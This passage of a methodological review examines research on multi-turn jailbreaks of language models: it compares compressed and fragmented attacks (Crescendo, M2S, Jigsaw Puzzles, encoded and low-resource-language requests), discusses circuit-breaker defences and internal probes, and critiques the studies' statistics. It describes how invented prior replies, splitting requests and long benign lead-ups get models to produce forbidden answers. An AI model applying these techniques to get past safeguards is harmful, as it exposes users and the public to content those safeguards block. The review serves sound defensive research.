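They single out two tactics as dependent on turns: telling the model to continue from its refusal, and inventing a moral dilemma. The counts hardly support this. Of the 18 conversations that used the first tactic, one scored lower as a single message, two scored higher, and ten scored at least 0.75 in both formats. Of the 77 that used the second, four scored lower, 13 scored higher, and 40 scored at least 0.75 in both formats.

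Rises outnumber falls for each of the 26 tactics. If the comparison used the best of the three formats, that choice partly explains the imbalance, because a rise requires only one format to succeed, while a fall requires all three to score zero.

Having only one run per model matters much more here than it did for the averages. With 537 conversations, lucky and unlucky runs largely cancel out in the overall success rate. But we'd expect about four of these 77 conversations to score zero if each had a 5% chance of doing so on any run, whatever the format. Repeated runs would show whether the same four fail each time.

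More than half of the conversations in which the user told the model to continue from a refusal kept their high scores when compressed into one message, even though the compressed version contains no refusal. This tactic should be the clearest case of dependence on a model's reply. Perhaps the other messages were enough to keep the scores high, or perhaps the models ignored the broken reference. In either case, the tactic analysis identifies no kind of conversation that clearly needs the model's earlier replies.

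### Crescendo in a single message

Some attacks also put the model's replies into the single message. Aqrawi and Abbasi (2024), in *Well, that escalated quickly*, condensed Crescendo into one user message that recounts an escalating conversation, including what the model supposedly said, and ends with the final request. The three simulated turns in each message appear as ordinary text, without the markers that would identify real replies.

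Aqrawi and Abbasi tested it mainly on two requests, one for swearing in a film script and one for a false rumour linking a famous singer to Hitler. The models included GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5, Claude Sonnet and several versions of Llama 3. They colour-coded the replies as jailbroken, refused or in between, and gave no success rates. Most models usually produced the swearing. Most also produced the rumour, but some Llama 3 models refused outright, and Claude Sonnet neither engaged with the request nor clearly rejected it.

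Aqrawi and Abbasi did not also send the same exchanges as a real conversation, so without a content-matched comparison we can't tell whether the single message did better, worse or equally well. The supplied replies could also already contain some of the forbidden language. That makes the message a little like many-shot jailbreaking, and the examples of compliance might have worked without any escalation.

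The result shows that such a message can work even if the model never agreed to anything, since a user can invent the earlier agreement. That fits the path explanation, under which replies written by the user work as well as real ones. Aqrawi and Abbasi report that the attack works better when the replies come from an actual earlier conversation, and suggest that the model recognises its own words. They give no figures, and replies from a conversation that worked may just have more effective content than invented ones.

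*Jigsaw Puzzles* (2024) is closer to a controlled test, although its attack splits a harmful question into fragments sent over several turns rather than escalating gradually. The paper reports that the attack was weaker when all the fragments arrived in one message, though it still worked fairly often on GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B. Another condition imitated the whole exchange within one message, including typical replies from the multi-turn runs, and worked better than the fragments alone. The replies, or the labels showing who had written what, therefore restored some of the attack's lost effectiveness. Compression can evidently weaken an attack designed around separate messages, even if it doesn't weaken the average MHJ conversation.

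### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the full M2S comparison on models from 2025 or 2026, but Kim and colleagues ran compressed conversations on newer models. They used the three original formats and two that their software developed. Each model received 100 prompts in each of the five formats, and an attempt counted as a success if it scored at least 0.70, instead of 0.25. The success rate was 64.8% on Qwen3-235B, 64.4% on GPT-4.1 and 47.0% on Claude 4 Sonnet. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each received 500 attempts, and none succeeded.

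Without a multi-turn baseline, these figures can't show whether multiple turns would have helped. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro may have learned to resist compressed conversations in particular, or they may have resisted the same requests in any form. Some of their replies could also have counted as successes under the original experiment's looser threshold.

Success rates also depend heavily on which conversations are tested. When Kim and colleagues ran a separate test of GPT-4.1 with the same five formats, judge and threshold but a different sample of prompts, the success rate was 44.8% instead of 64.4%. That gap of about 20 points is larger than any difference in M2S between the multi-turn conversations and a single format, which is a good reason to distrust comparisons between a compressed attack in one study and a multi-turn attack in another. *Defensive M2S* (2026) later used the same compression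 for defense, training safety classifiers on the shortened conversations.

The closest recent experiment deleted messages instead of joining them. In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) took successful conversations from two automated attacks, X-Teaming and TROJail, removed the earliest user messages, and ran the rest unchanged in a new conversation with fresh replies. They then looked for the shortest remaining series that scored within a small margin of the original. In the novel example, this would mean dropping the question about the setting, then also dropping the one about the characters, so that only the question about the last chapter remains.

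Among 111 successful five-turn conversations from X-Teaming, the shortest series of messages that still worked averaged 51% of the original length, or between two and three messages. Two-turn conversations are the most relevant here, because deleting the first message leaves a single one. The averages Wei and colleagues report imply that the last message alone was enough in about 54% of the two-turn successes from X-Teaming and 64% of those from TROJail.

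The attacks may need more history than these figures suggest. The measure takes the shortest series that succeeds, and each shorter series is another chance to succeed, so a lucky run can make a conversation look more compressible than it is. A conversation that never succeeds again at any length is left out of the average, so it can't raise it.

Even so, many final messages worked without rewording or the earlier text. In those cases, neither a series of agreements nor accumulated content was necessary, because neither was in the model's input. Wei and colleagues point out that the attacker may still have needed the deleted turns to work out what to ask at the end.

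## Does cutting one message into several turns change the outcome?

Cutting one message into several turns can greatly change the success rate, but whether the rate rises or falls depends on the model and on the kind of answer requested. M2S took conversations that red-teamers had refined for multi-turn use and compressed each into a single message. The reverse design divides a single message into several turns.

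Dividing a message also reduces the problem of the model's missing replies. Suppose a user sends the question about the novel's ending in three fragments, and the assistant answers the first two with "Go on". These replies add nothing about the plot, whereas the assistant's replies in the gradual conversation introduced the lighthouse. Since the user provides all the relevant material in both the whole and the divided message, any difference in success probably comes from structure or from the model's difficulty in following a question that arrives in fragments.

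### One run per request

Gibbs and colleagues gave eight models the same encoded harmful requests, both in a single message and split over several turns. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, three versions of Claude 3 and two of Llama 3. The researchers encoded the requests because plain ones had almost never worked in early tests, so there would have been almost nothing to compare. They labelled 382 observations by hand and dropped the results they found ambiguous. Each observation covered one request on one model in both formats.

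The requests succeeded 21.0% of the time when sent in one message and 24.1% when split over several turns. With a sample of this size, chance could easily produce a gap of 3.1 percentage points.

Gibbs and colleagues put more weight on the requests that worked in only one format. For Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful requests worked only when spread over several turns, and 8.3% worked only as a single message. They conclude that a developer who tested Opus only with single messages would have missed 41.7% of its successful jailbreaks.

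Opus's two figures add up to a disagreement of 50%, which chance alone could easily produce. At an average success rate of about 22.5%, the noise formula from the discussion of experimental design gives a disagreement of 87% if all requests are equally hard. Uneven difficulty lowers this, but we would still expect 50% if, whatever the format, some requests never worked and the rest worked two times in three.

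The direction of the disagreement is more informative, because chance should produce about as many requests that work only over several turns as requests that work only in one message. The result depends on the counts, which Gibbs and colleagues don't give. The percentages fit either 5 requests against 1, out of 12 successes, or 10 against 2, out of 24. An exact McNemar test, which calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least this uneven, gives a p-value of about 0.22 for 5 against 1 and 0.04 for 10 against 2. Other figures in the paper suggest that Opus received either 31 or 62 requests, which doesn't settle which counts are correct.

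Even a p-value of 0.04 is weak evidence when it comes from the model with the most lopsided split out of eight. If the format made no difference to any of them, the chance that at least one would show a split this lopsided could be as high as 27%.

GPT-3.5 showed the opposite pattern. Every request that worked on it over several turns also worked in one message, and a third of the successful requests worked only in one message. Gibbs and colleagues ran each prompt only once, but they doubt that random variation explains all the differences, since several models were clearly more vulnerable to one format than the other.

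### Did the model understand the request?

Lower comprehension alone could explain the GPT-3.5 result. The model understood 25.0% of the requests when each came in one message and 16.7% when each was split over several turns, a third fewer. Successful jailbreaks also fell by a third. Splitting the requests may have confused the model without making it more likely to refuse.

The same can't be true of Opus, which answered more requests when they were split across several turns, even though it understood slightly fewer of them (87.1%, compared with 93.5% in one message).

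Six of the eight models understood fewer requests over turns than in one message. Comprehension fell from 77.1% to 58.6% on GPT-4 and from 67.4% to 47.8% on Llama 3 8B, but rose on GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet. When Gibbs and colleagues counted only the requests that a model had understood, the success rate was 28.7% in one message and 36.1% over turns, so the gap grew from 3.1 points to 7.4. They also made a better comparison, using only requests that a model had understood in both formats. When the two formats still gave different results, it was usually the multi-turn version that worked. They suggest that multi-turn attacks may be more powerful once models are capable enough to follow them.

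That may be right, but their definition of understanding makes the evidence weaker than it looks. They counted every refusal as a sign that the model had understood. A model might refuse an encoded message because it looks suspicious, without having worked out what it says, and that refusal would stay in the calculation while a confused answer would be excluded.

Suppose an attack succeeds 20 times out of 100 in each format. In one message, the model refuses 50 times and gives 30 confused answers, while over several turns it refuses 35 times and gives 45 confused answers. If we exclude the confused answers, the success rate among "understood" requests is 20/70 (29%) in one message and 20/55 (36%) over several turns. These rates are close to the published figures, even though the attack in this example works equally often in both formats.

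The gap also came mainly from requests for an encoded answer. Among understood requests of this kind, success rose from 38.6% in one message to 54.1% over several turns. For requests for an answer in ordinary text, it rose only from 22.9% to 26.7%. The ordinary-text comparison is closer to a gradual escalation jailbreak, where the user normally wants a readable answer.

### A repeat with more runs

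A follow-up by an overlapping team found that division usually made the attack less successful. Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025), in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, compared whole and divided requests that asked for an answer in encoded text, Welsh or Tamil. They used StrongREJECT as the judge and counted any score above zero as a success. The success rates for five models, in percent, were:

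| Model | Encoded, one message | Encoded, turns | Welsh, one message | Welsh, turns | Tamil, one message | Tamil, turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 40 | 27 | 61 | 30 | 32 | 20 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 26 | 40 | 84 | 72 | 33 | 36 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10 | 21 | 11 | 8 | 36 | 10 |
| GPT-3.5 | 48 | 43 | 48 | 14 | 12 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 42 | 48 | 58 | 4 | 19 | 3 |

Splitting the message into several turns lowered the attack's success rate in 11 of the 15 comparisons, and the average change was a drop of 11.7 points. Opus again resisted the multi-turn version less well than the single message when the answer was to be encoded, but the difference was small for Welsh answers and reversed for Tamil ones. Its apparent weakness to multi-turn attacks in the first study therefore depends on the kind of answer requested.

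Broomfield and colleagues describe these figures as means over three runs, though they count a request as successful if any run works. Either way, both formats got the same number of tries, so neither had the advantage that best-of-three scoring gave to single messages in M2S.

GPT-4's drop from 58% to 4% on Welsh answers is far too large to be noise, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 was more cautious when a request was split across several turns. A model can score zero because it refused or because it failed to work out the request, and in the first study GPT-4 understood considerably fewer requests when they were split.

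Broomfield and colleagues say that their design isolates the effect of structure because the meaning stays constant. The meaning of the user's text does stay constant, but the conversation also contains the model's replies. In a conversation that both papers print in full, the user sends twelve messages, and Opus acknowledges most of the pieces and repeats the growing list of what it has received. The replies add no new facts, but they make much of the material appear repeatedly in the conversation. This repetition might help the model keep track of the pieces, or it might make the final request less noticeable.

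In another part of the study, Broomfield and colleagues put harmful text into images. The average success rate was 16.4% with one image and 28.4% with several, apparently all sent in a single message. Gemini 1.5 Flash was an exception and resisted several images slightly better than one. Dividing material seems to matter even within a single message, so a difference between one message and several turns could come from the division alone.

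### Pieces, prepared replies and real turns

The design of *Jigsaw Puzzles* can partly separate these effects. The researchers tested the attack on 189 harmful questions, with five attempts per question, and ran the whole experiment three times. That gives 2,835 attempts per model in each condition, so chance in single runs can't explain the large differences between conditions.

All of the conditions except the direct request include an opening instruction that tells the model how to answer. In one control, the user gives this instruction and then asks the whole question in the next turn. The other conditions use pieces of the question, sent in one message, in a simulated dialogue with prepared replies, or over real turns. The success rates by attempt, in percent, were:

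| Model | Direct request | Whole question after the instruction | Pieces in one message | Simulated dialogue | Pieces over real turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.04 | 37.81 | 35.06 | 44.52 | 52.70 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12.59 | 27.73 | 87.87 | 86.88 | 86.88 |
| GPT-4 | 0.85 | 91.64 | 90.48 | 91.96 | 93.65 |
| GPT-4o | 3.60 | 6.56 | 10.86 | 17.57 | 66.81 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.95 | 61.62 | 38.48 | 89.10 | 86.63 |

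On GPT-4, neither the pieces nor the turns made much difference, because the opening instruction was enough to get an answer to the whole question 91.64% of the time. Division mattered a great deal on Llama 3.1 70B, but putting the pieces into separate turns added nothing. (With a coarser division, real turns did slightly better than one message, at 79.93% against 74.64%.)

GPT-4o resisted the pieces in one message almost as well as the whole question. When the pieces were sent over real turns, the attack's success rate was 56 points higher. *Jigsaw Puzzles* attributes the weaker performance of single messages mainly to the pieces arriving together, which tends to trigger the model's safeguards. GPT-4o's results fit that explanation, but GPT-4's and Llama's don't.

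The simulated dialogue, which included author labels and prepared replies agreeing to continue, raised success on GPT-4o mini from 38% to 89%. This was slightly above the rate for real turns, so the prepared replies worked as well as the model's own. The simulated dialogue closed about half the gap to the real-turn rate on Gemini 1.5 Pro, but only about an eighth on GPT-4o.

The remaining gap on GPT-4o depends on how the simulated dialogue reached the model. The researchers report simulating the exchange "within a single-turn input", but their example uses the user and assistant labels that chat software normally converts into official markers. If the software converted them, GPT-4o received nearly the same transcript as in a real conversation, and the attack's success rate should have been similar. If the labels were ordinary text in one user message, the input was closer to a flattened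 transcript.

A further experiment makes the second reading more likely. In some real conversations, GPT-4o refused after receiving the last piece, before the user had asked it to begin. The researchers replaced these refusals with a short cooperative reply and continued the conversation. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 66.81% to 86.28%, while the rate changed by about two points on GPT-4 and by less than two on the other three models.

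After this edit, the real conversations contained much the same text as the simulated dialogue, with cooperative replies throughout, but they succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 18% for the simulated dialogue. A gap that large would be surprising if GPT-4o had received both with the same official markers. If the simulated dialogue was plain text, the gap is evidence of a large structure effect on GPT-4o. But this relies on an inference about the software, and small differences in the wording of the replies may also have mattered.

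The edit also shows that an earlier refusal in the transcript can make another refusal more likely. Unlike the one-message version, real turns give the model several chances to write such a refusal. Comparing the two formats may therefore understate how much real turns help the attack when the model cooperates throughout.

### How closely the versions match

None of the comparisons in *Jigsaw Puzzles* is exactly content-matched. The conversation opens with an instruction to wait for all the pieces and includes a final message with the instruction to begin. The one-message version omits both, numbers the pieces and contains no replies. The simulated dialogue restores the waiting instruction, the final message and the replies, and adds author labels. Any of these changes could have caused the jump on GPT-4o mini.

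The simulated dialogue and the real turns are a closer match because the user's wording is almost the same in both. But the live replies vary between attempts and may include refusals, whereas the prepared replies are always cooperative.

*Jigsaw Puzzles* doesn't label comprehension separately, so comprehension is harder to assess than in the study by Gibbs and colleagues, but it seems to have mattered. When the researchers split the questions into single words, the multi-turn success rate on Gemini 1.5 Pro was only 28.22%, lower than for the whole question. They observed that models sometimes answered only part of a question or failed to put the words back together.

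The judge was also less reliable for GPT-4o mini. Its agreement with a combined human and GPT-4 evaluation was 0.55, compared with 0.83 for GPT-4o, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o mini gave partial answers more often and that the judge wrongly counted some of them as successes. The exact figures for GPT-4o mini are therefore less trustworthy, but judging errors would have to differ greatly between formats to explain a gap of about 50 points.

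### Current models

The effect of turns still varies in direction on newer models, but the evidence comes from ordinary requests rather than jailbreaks. *DailySafe* (Deng, Rong and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on 195 conversations about everyday tasks. The users mean no harm, but something in an earlier turn makes a later request risky. For example, a user prepares raw chicken on a cutting board and later wants to cut tomatoes on it, without saying that the board is clean. A safe reply must warn about contamination.

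The researchers gave the models each conversation in three or four turns, then merged the user's messages and photographs, in the same order, into one request. On average, merging lowered the share of safe results by 1.2 points, but it raised the share on seven models and lowered it on nine. The largest changes were a rise of 6.5 points on Gemini 3.5 Flash and a fall of 10.8 on MiMo-V2.6-Flash. The share rose by 0.2 points on Claude Opus 5.5 and fell by 2.7 on GPT-6 Sol. Each figure is an average of three runs, so the largest changes are unlikely to be just noise.

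Merging removes the models' earlier replies, as it does in M2S. It also gives a model fewer chances to fail, because Deng and colleagues count a conversation as unsafe if any reply gives unsafe advice, and a model that reads the merged request writes only one reply. All else being equal, this should make the merged version look safer, but most models did slightly worse on it.

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how often eight models refused tasks from AgentHarm, a collection of harmful tasks for AI agents, in a single exchange and over a full run of many turns. The two refusal rates differed by 6.3 points on average. Four models refused more often in the single exchange and four in the full run. The prompts and available tools also differed, and the paper says the comparison wasn't controlled.

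### Division without escalation

The encoded requests and the fragments in *Jigsaw Puzzles* don't escalate. In these divided attacks, the pieces mean little until the model puts them together, and then the whole forbidden request appears at once. Each question in the gradual conversation about the novel makes sense on its own, so the model doesn't have to reassemble anything, and the loss of comprehension over turns may be much smaller.

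The experiment also doesn't test boundary erosion proper, because the model never complies with a milder version of the harmful request. At most, it agrees to receive another piece. Like Jordan's factual warm-up question, this tests only the cruder idea that any agreement helps the attack. If that were true, splitting the message into turns should help on every model, but the attack's success rate on Claude 3 Haiku with encoded answers fell from 40% to 27%.

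Still, the results on GPT-4o suggest that splitting a request into separate messages can raise the success rate by tens of points, even without gradual steps. If a gradual conversation succeeds more often than its compressed version on such a model, some of the advantage may come from the splitting alone. A control for measuring what escalation adds would need the same number of messages and no escalation, such as the blunt question about the novel's ending sent in fragments.

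## Does the model treat a conversation differently from the same text in one message?

A small Llama model treated successful Crescendo conversations almost the same way when the whole text arrived in one user message. Bullwinkel and colleagues put each of five conversations, replies included, into a single message and compared the model's internal activity and output with those from the original conversation. The test is very small, and *Jigsaw Puzzles* found a large gap between real turns and a single message on GPT-4o, so other models may behave differently.

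The researchers used the standard Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a copy that Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) had hardened with a defence called circuit breakers, described in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. The hardened copy resists most single-message attacks, but Crescendo often succeeds against it, so it at first seems weak against the turn structure itself.

### How circuit breakers work

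A language model turns each token it reads into a list of numbers, called an internal representation, and updates that list in a series of layers. In Llama 3 8B, each list has 4,096 numbers. The numbers depend on the context as well as the token, so "bank" gets different numbers after "river" than after "savings".

Most safety training teaches a model to refuse. Zou and colleagues instead tried to disrupt the representations that a model needs for writing a harmful answer. They kept one copy of the model fixed and trained another on two collections of text, one harmful and one ordinary, with a different penalty for each:

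harmful text: max(0, cos(h, h′))

ordinary text: ‖h − h′‖

Here h is the fixed copy's representation of a piece of text and h′ is the trained copy's. The cosine is 1 if h and h′ point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Training therefore turns the representations of harmful text away from their original direction and keeps those of ordinary text close to where they were. If the trained model starts a harmful answer, it should stop or produce gibberish.

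Zou and colleagues removed the harmful requests from the training examples and kept only the answers, to get around the model's existing tendency to refuse. They argued that the defence should work against any attack, because the representations behind a harmful answer don't depend on how the user obtained it. Across nine attacks and one test with plain requests, the average success rate on Llama 3 8B fell from 38.1% to 3.8%.

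Crescendo still succeeded in 54.2% of attempts on the hardened model, compared with 64.2% on the standard one, although by the same argument it should have failed too. Bullwinkel and colleagues made 20 automated Crescendo attempts at each of ten requests, allowing up to ten turns and ten retractions per attempt.

### One answer in four contexts

The judge models in those automated runs didn't always apply the researchers' definition of success, so the researchers carried out five attacks by hand for the detailed analysis. They held each forbidden answer fixed and changed only what came before it.

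Bullwinkel and colleagues used probes to measure how each model represented the answer. A probe is a small classifier that sorts a model's internal representation of a token into one of two groups, in this case harmful or ordinary. They trained one for each model on 2,400 harmful and 2,400 ordinary pairs of requests and replies from the collections that Zou and colleagues had used. The reading for a context is the percentage of the answer's tokens that the probe classifies as harmful.

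| What comes before the answer | Probe reading | What the hardened model did when it wrote its own reply |
|---|---|---|
| The full conversation | Low | Gave the forbidden answer (the researchers chose conversations that had worked) |
| The flattened transcript | Nearly the same as for the conversation | Gave the forbidden answer in four cases and refused in one |
| The conversation with earlier replies masked | Higher in some cases, little changed in others | Not reported |
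| The direct request | Much higher | Refused in four cases and produced gibberish in one |

Removing the markers that identified the model's earlier replies made almost no difference to the readings, as the content and path explanations predict.

The hardened model's replies support the same conclusion, but only weakly. Bullwinkel and colleagues print one reply to each flattened transcript, and four successes in five tries are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 28% to 99%. We also don't know how often the five original conversations would succeed if rerun. The single refusal could therefore be due to the change in structure or to chance.

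That refusal, to a conversation about firearms, also shows that probe readings can't replace a test of the model's behaviour. The researchers report that the two formats' readings matched closely and mention no exceptions, yet the model complied in one format and refused in the other. Whether a model refuses usually depends on the first few words of its reply, whereas the probe measures how the model represents an answer that someone has already supplied.

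In the masked condition, only the user's messages could influence how the model processed the final answer. This resembles a compressed version, except that the messages stayed separate. If the path explanation is right, masking the model's replies should affect the reading, and in some conversations the reading did rise. In others it hardly changed, and Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that the user's messages had most of the influence in those conversations.

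Masking may understate how much the earlier replies contribute, because the fixed answer probably repeats much of their content, as a paragraph about the ending would mention the lighthouse again. If the mask applied only to the final answer, some information from the replies could also have reached it through the user's later messages, which the model had processed with the replies unmasked.

The direct request consistently raised the reading. This is the largest difference in the experiment, but it has little to do with turns, because the direct request has different wording and lacks the earlier text. A fairer comparison would put a direct request at the end of the full conversation.

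### What the probes might be measuring

Bullwinkel and colleagues concluded that Crescendo keeps the model's representations in a "benign" region. The model complies with each message because none has an explicitly harmful context. By the last turn, it has everything needed to produce the forbidden answer but still represents that answer as harmless.

They acknowledge that the probes may have picked up some other difference between the training examples and the Crescendo conversations. One possibility is that, because the training examples paired requests with replies, a probe learned to react to an openly harmful request nearby as well as to a harmful reply. A direct request would then raise the probe's reading even if the model's representation of the answer stayed the same.

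Another possible explanation is that a long, polite lead-up may look more like the ordinary examples, some of which came from a collection of instructional conversations. Putting an unrelated harmless conversation of the same length before the forbidden answer would test this. If the reading fell just as far, the probes would be responding to the length or tone of the lead-up and not to the gradual approach.

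The probes were 99.7% and 99.9% accurate on held-out examples, but the researchers seem to have split the examples by token, so tokens from one reply could appear in both the training and the test data. The test examples were also single requests, like the training examples, so the accuracy figures don't measure how well the probes work on conversations.

These doubts affect the comparison between the conversation and its flattened transcript less than they affect the other results. Both versions have the same lead-up, tone and wording, and nearly the same length, so a probe that responded to any of those would respond to both versions. The two formats could still differ in some way that these probes can't detect.

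### Restoring the conversation turn by turn

Bullwinkel and colleagues also started with only the last user message and added the earlier turns back one at a time, most recent first. In the novel example, the model would first get only the question about the last chapter, then also the turn about the two sisters, and finally the one about the harbour town.

The probe tended to classify a smaller share of the answer as harmful as more turns were restored. The largest drop usually came when the turn just before the last message was restored, which happened first. The firearms conversation was again the exception.

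Slow accumulation of text or compliance does not easily explain a sudden drop. If each small agreement made the model slightly less resistant, we'd expect each restored turn to lower the reading by a similar amount. The result fits better with the experiment by Wei and colleagues, in which the later half of a conversation was enough on average.

Still, it doesn't refute accumulation. The model wrote the reply in the turn before the last with the whole conversation in its context, so that reply contains much of what the earlier turns built up. The last message may also make little sense without that reply.

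The probe could also exaggerate the jump because it classifies each token as either harmful or not, so the share of harmful tokens can change abruptly when the representations shift only slightly. Suppose 60 of an answer's 100 tokens are just on the harmful side of the probe's threshold. A small shift could move all 60 across it and lower the share by 60 percentage points, and another shift of the same size would change nothing. Restoring the opening turn first, or replacing the real turn with an unrelated one, would show how much of the jump depends on that turn's content.

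### Is the hardened model weak against turns?

When Bullwinkel and colleagues flattened multi-turn conversations into single messages, four out of five got past the hardened model's circuit breakers. This suggests that the defence failed against the text of the conversations, and that splitting the text into turns made little difference. Bullwinkel and colleagues instead describe the failure as a gap between single-turn defences and multi-turn attacks.

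Comparing 3.8% for other attacks with 54.2% for Crescendo can't show whether the model treats a conversation differently from the same text in one message. The two figures come from different requests and judges, and Crescendo can also reword a failed question and adapt to the model's replies.

The same is true of the evidence from human attackers. Li, Han and colleagues compared human red-teamers with six automated single-turn attacks on three hardened versions of Llama 3 8B, including the one with circuit breakers. The humans' success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher, even though a request counted as an automated success if any of the six attacks worked. But up to three people could try each request. Li, Han and colleagues urge caution about comparing the two, and suggest a future experiment that limits red-teamers to one turn. That would be a much better test, since the attackers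 would be people in both conditions.

The hardened model also fails without any conversation. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, reached a 100% success rate against it by altering the numbers that the model receives in place of words. They call this an unrealistically strong attack against proprietary models, whose inner workings users can't access, so the result is weak evidence of what ordinary users could do. But it shows that the model could still produce harmful answers.

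The circuit breakers probably missed the harmful answers because Zou and colleagues trained them on such answers without a lead-up. A long, harmless-looking lead-up may change the representations enough that the defence no longer detects the answer. If so, training on flattened transcripts should also protect the model against the original conversations. If the turns themselves matter, that protection should carry over poorly.

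The path explanation accounts for why an attacker would still use a conversation. Bullwinkel and colleagues call the flattened version impractical as an attack, since the attacker has to supply the replies the model wrote after small steps. But their experiment didn't include larger steps or replies from another source, so it doesn't test the path explanation directly.

### Harm that becomes easier to detect

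*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026) studied more models and found that flattening does change what happens inside them. Husieva and Alvarez used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and three automated attacks, including Crescendo and X-Teaming. They generated attacks with harmful goals and ordinary conversations with harmless ones, averaged the models' representations of each kind, and took the difference between the averages as a "harmfulness direction".

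The further a representation points along this direction, the more it resembles the harmful group. Husieva and Alvarez tested how well this measure separates new harmful conversations from new harmless ones. They used the full conversation, the current message alone, and the full conversation put into one user message. They also tried putting the harmful goal after unrelated harmless turns.

Separation was best with the full conversation in separate turns. Removing the history generally lowered it, and so did putting the whole conversation into one message. So the division into turns seems to affect these models internally, which we would not have expected from the near-identical readings on Llama 3 8B.

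Separation also improved as the conversations went on. Husieva and Alvarez conclude that multi-turn attacks don't work by hiding their harmfulness from the model, which seems to contradict the account that Crescendo stays in a benign region.

The two findings can both be right, because they compare different things. Bullwinkel and colleagues asked whether a Crescendo answer looks more like a harmful or an ordinary reply to a single request. Husieva and Alvarez asked whether harmful conversations differ from harmless ones. Every conversation could become more like the ordinary examples while the harmful and harmless ones become less like each other. The first study also took its measurements in the model's final answer, and the second took them at the end of the user's message, before the model had replied. Later messages in an attack are often more explicit, as Husieva and Alvarez point out,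 which would make them easier to recognise whatever the format.

If flattening a conversation into one message makes harm harder for the model to detect, keeping the turns should help the defence rather than the attacker. But recognising harm and refusing are partly separate in these models, and Husieva and Alvarez found only a weak relation between the harmfulness direction and the direction that separated successful from failed attacks. They report no success rates for the flattened transcripts. At least the multi-turn version of their harmfulness direction also came from ordinary conversations in turns, so it might fit a long single message badly for reasons unrelated to safety.

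### Attention and the state of the conversation

Other researchers explain multi-turn jailbreaks by attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the model as it processes the current one. In *Multi-Turn Jailbreaking Large Language Models via Attention Shifting*, Du, Mo and colleagues (2025) compared single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks and found that successful multi-turn ones disperse the model's attention to words associated with harm, especially in its earlier replies.

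Some dispersal would happen with any long text because attention weights add up to one. The average weight is 1% with 100 tokens and 0.1% with 1,000. A transcript flattened into one message is about as long as the original conversation, so it should spread the weights in much the same way. Showing that turns cause the effect would require comparing attention to the same words in both formats.

Du and colleagues used their finding to build an attack from invented conversation histories, and report that it beat existing attacks on three models. This fits the path explanation, as do Aqrawi and Abbasi's results. *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) also reports 90% success for simulated dialogues on gpt-oss-120b, compared with 56% for Crescendo. However, the simulated dialogues came from a software search for effective ones, and the two attacks contained different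 text.

*State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026) emphasizes the conversation's evolving state and argues that tests of isolated requests miss many of the resulting failures. That is quite possible, but it doesn't show whether the failures come from the turn structure or the accumulated text, since a transcript put into one message contains the same words as the conversation.

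The content of earlier turns clearly matters in current models. In some of their everyday safety conversations, Deng and colleagues kept the final request fixed and changed whether an earlier turn had dealt with the risk. All four models they tested advised going ahead more often when it had. The content explanation accounts for this result without turn boundaries or labels.

### Author labels

A flattened transcript lacks the official markers, but the earlier replies still sound like a chat assistant, and models may go by the sound.

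Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, built probes to measure this. They took neutral passages from the web and put each one inside the markers for five roles in turn, such as the user, the assistant and the assistant's private reasoning. Because the passages were the same for every role, a probe could learn only the effect of the markers. They then applied the probes in gpt-oss-20b to a short conversation about gardening.

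With the correct markers, the probe gave the model's reasoning text an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The average was 83% when the researchers removed every marker, and 85% when they put the whole conversation inside a single user message. In that single message, the reasoning was marked as user text, but the probe gave it only a 2% average probability of being user text. In a larger test on four models and 200 real conversations, text in the style of a user still looked mostly like user text after the researchers had marked it as tool output.

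If Llama 3 8B works the same way, Bullwinkel and colleagues may have found only a small difference because the model still treated the earlier replies as its own after flattening. Their result would then count against the importance of official markers and message boundaries, but not against boundary erosion, because the model would still, in effect, be reading a record of its own compliance.

To rule this out, an experimenter could rewrite the earlier replies in a different style while keeping their facts, or present them as someone else's notes. In the novel example, the harbour town and the lighthouse would appear in a letter from a reader instead of in the assistant's voice. If the final question succeeded just as often, the attack would not need the model's own earlier compliance. If it succeeded much less often, the flattened transcript had preserved the part of the structure that mattered.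 The experimenter would need to try more than one new style, because a style could itself affect refusals.

Models also seem to differ in how much they still treat the assistant's replies as their own once a conversation is flattened into one message. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) merged several consecutive messages into one and asked models whether a particular passage was a tool result. The passage's content hardly ever misled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but it misled GPT-5.4 more often, and Qwen3.5-27B failed completely. These conversations involved users, assistants and tools, but no jailbreaks. Still, the results suggest that flattening a conversation could stop Gemini 3.6 Flash from treating the assistant's replies as its own, while GPT-5.4 might still largely do so. The same flattened transcript might therefore test different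 things on the two models.

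## Do the order, number and size of the steps matter?

Flattening a conversation into one message keeps the text in the same order, so it doesn't test whether the requests have to escalate step by step. The most direct test would shuffle the earlier turns of a saved escalating conversation and then ask the same final question. Nobody appears to have published that test, or a version that reverses or merges the turns while keeping their text. The closest experiments all also change something else.

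### What shuffling should do

Suppose the conversation about the novel is longer, with four questions about the setting, the sisters, the lighthouse and the elder sister's secret before the one about the last chapter. An experimenter saves these four turns and rearranges them, always keeping the question about the last chapter at the end.

The content explanation predicts no change, provided the model can still follow the conversation. The path explanation also predicts no change if the replies are saved, but it predicts a fall if they are fresh, because a model that gets the question about the secret first may refuse it or never mention the lighthouse.

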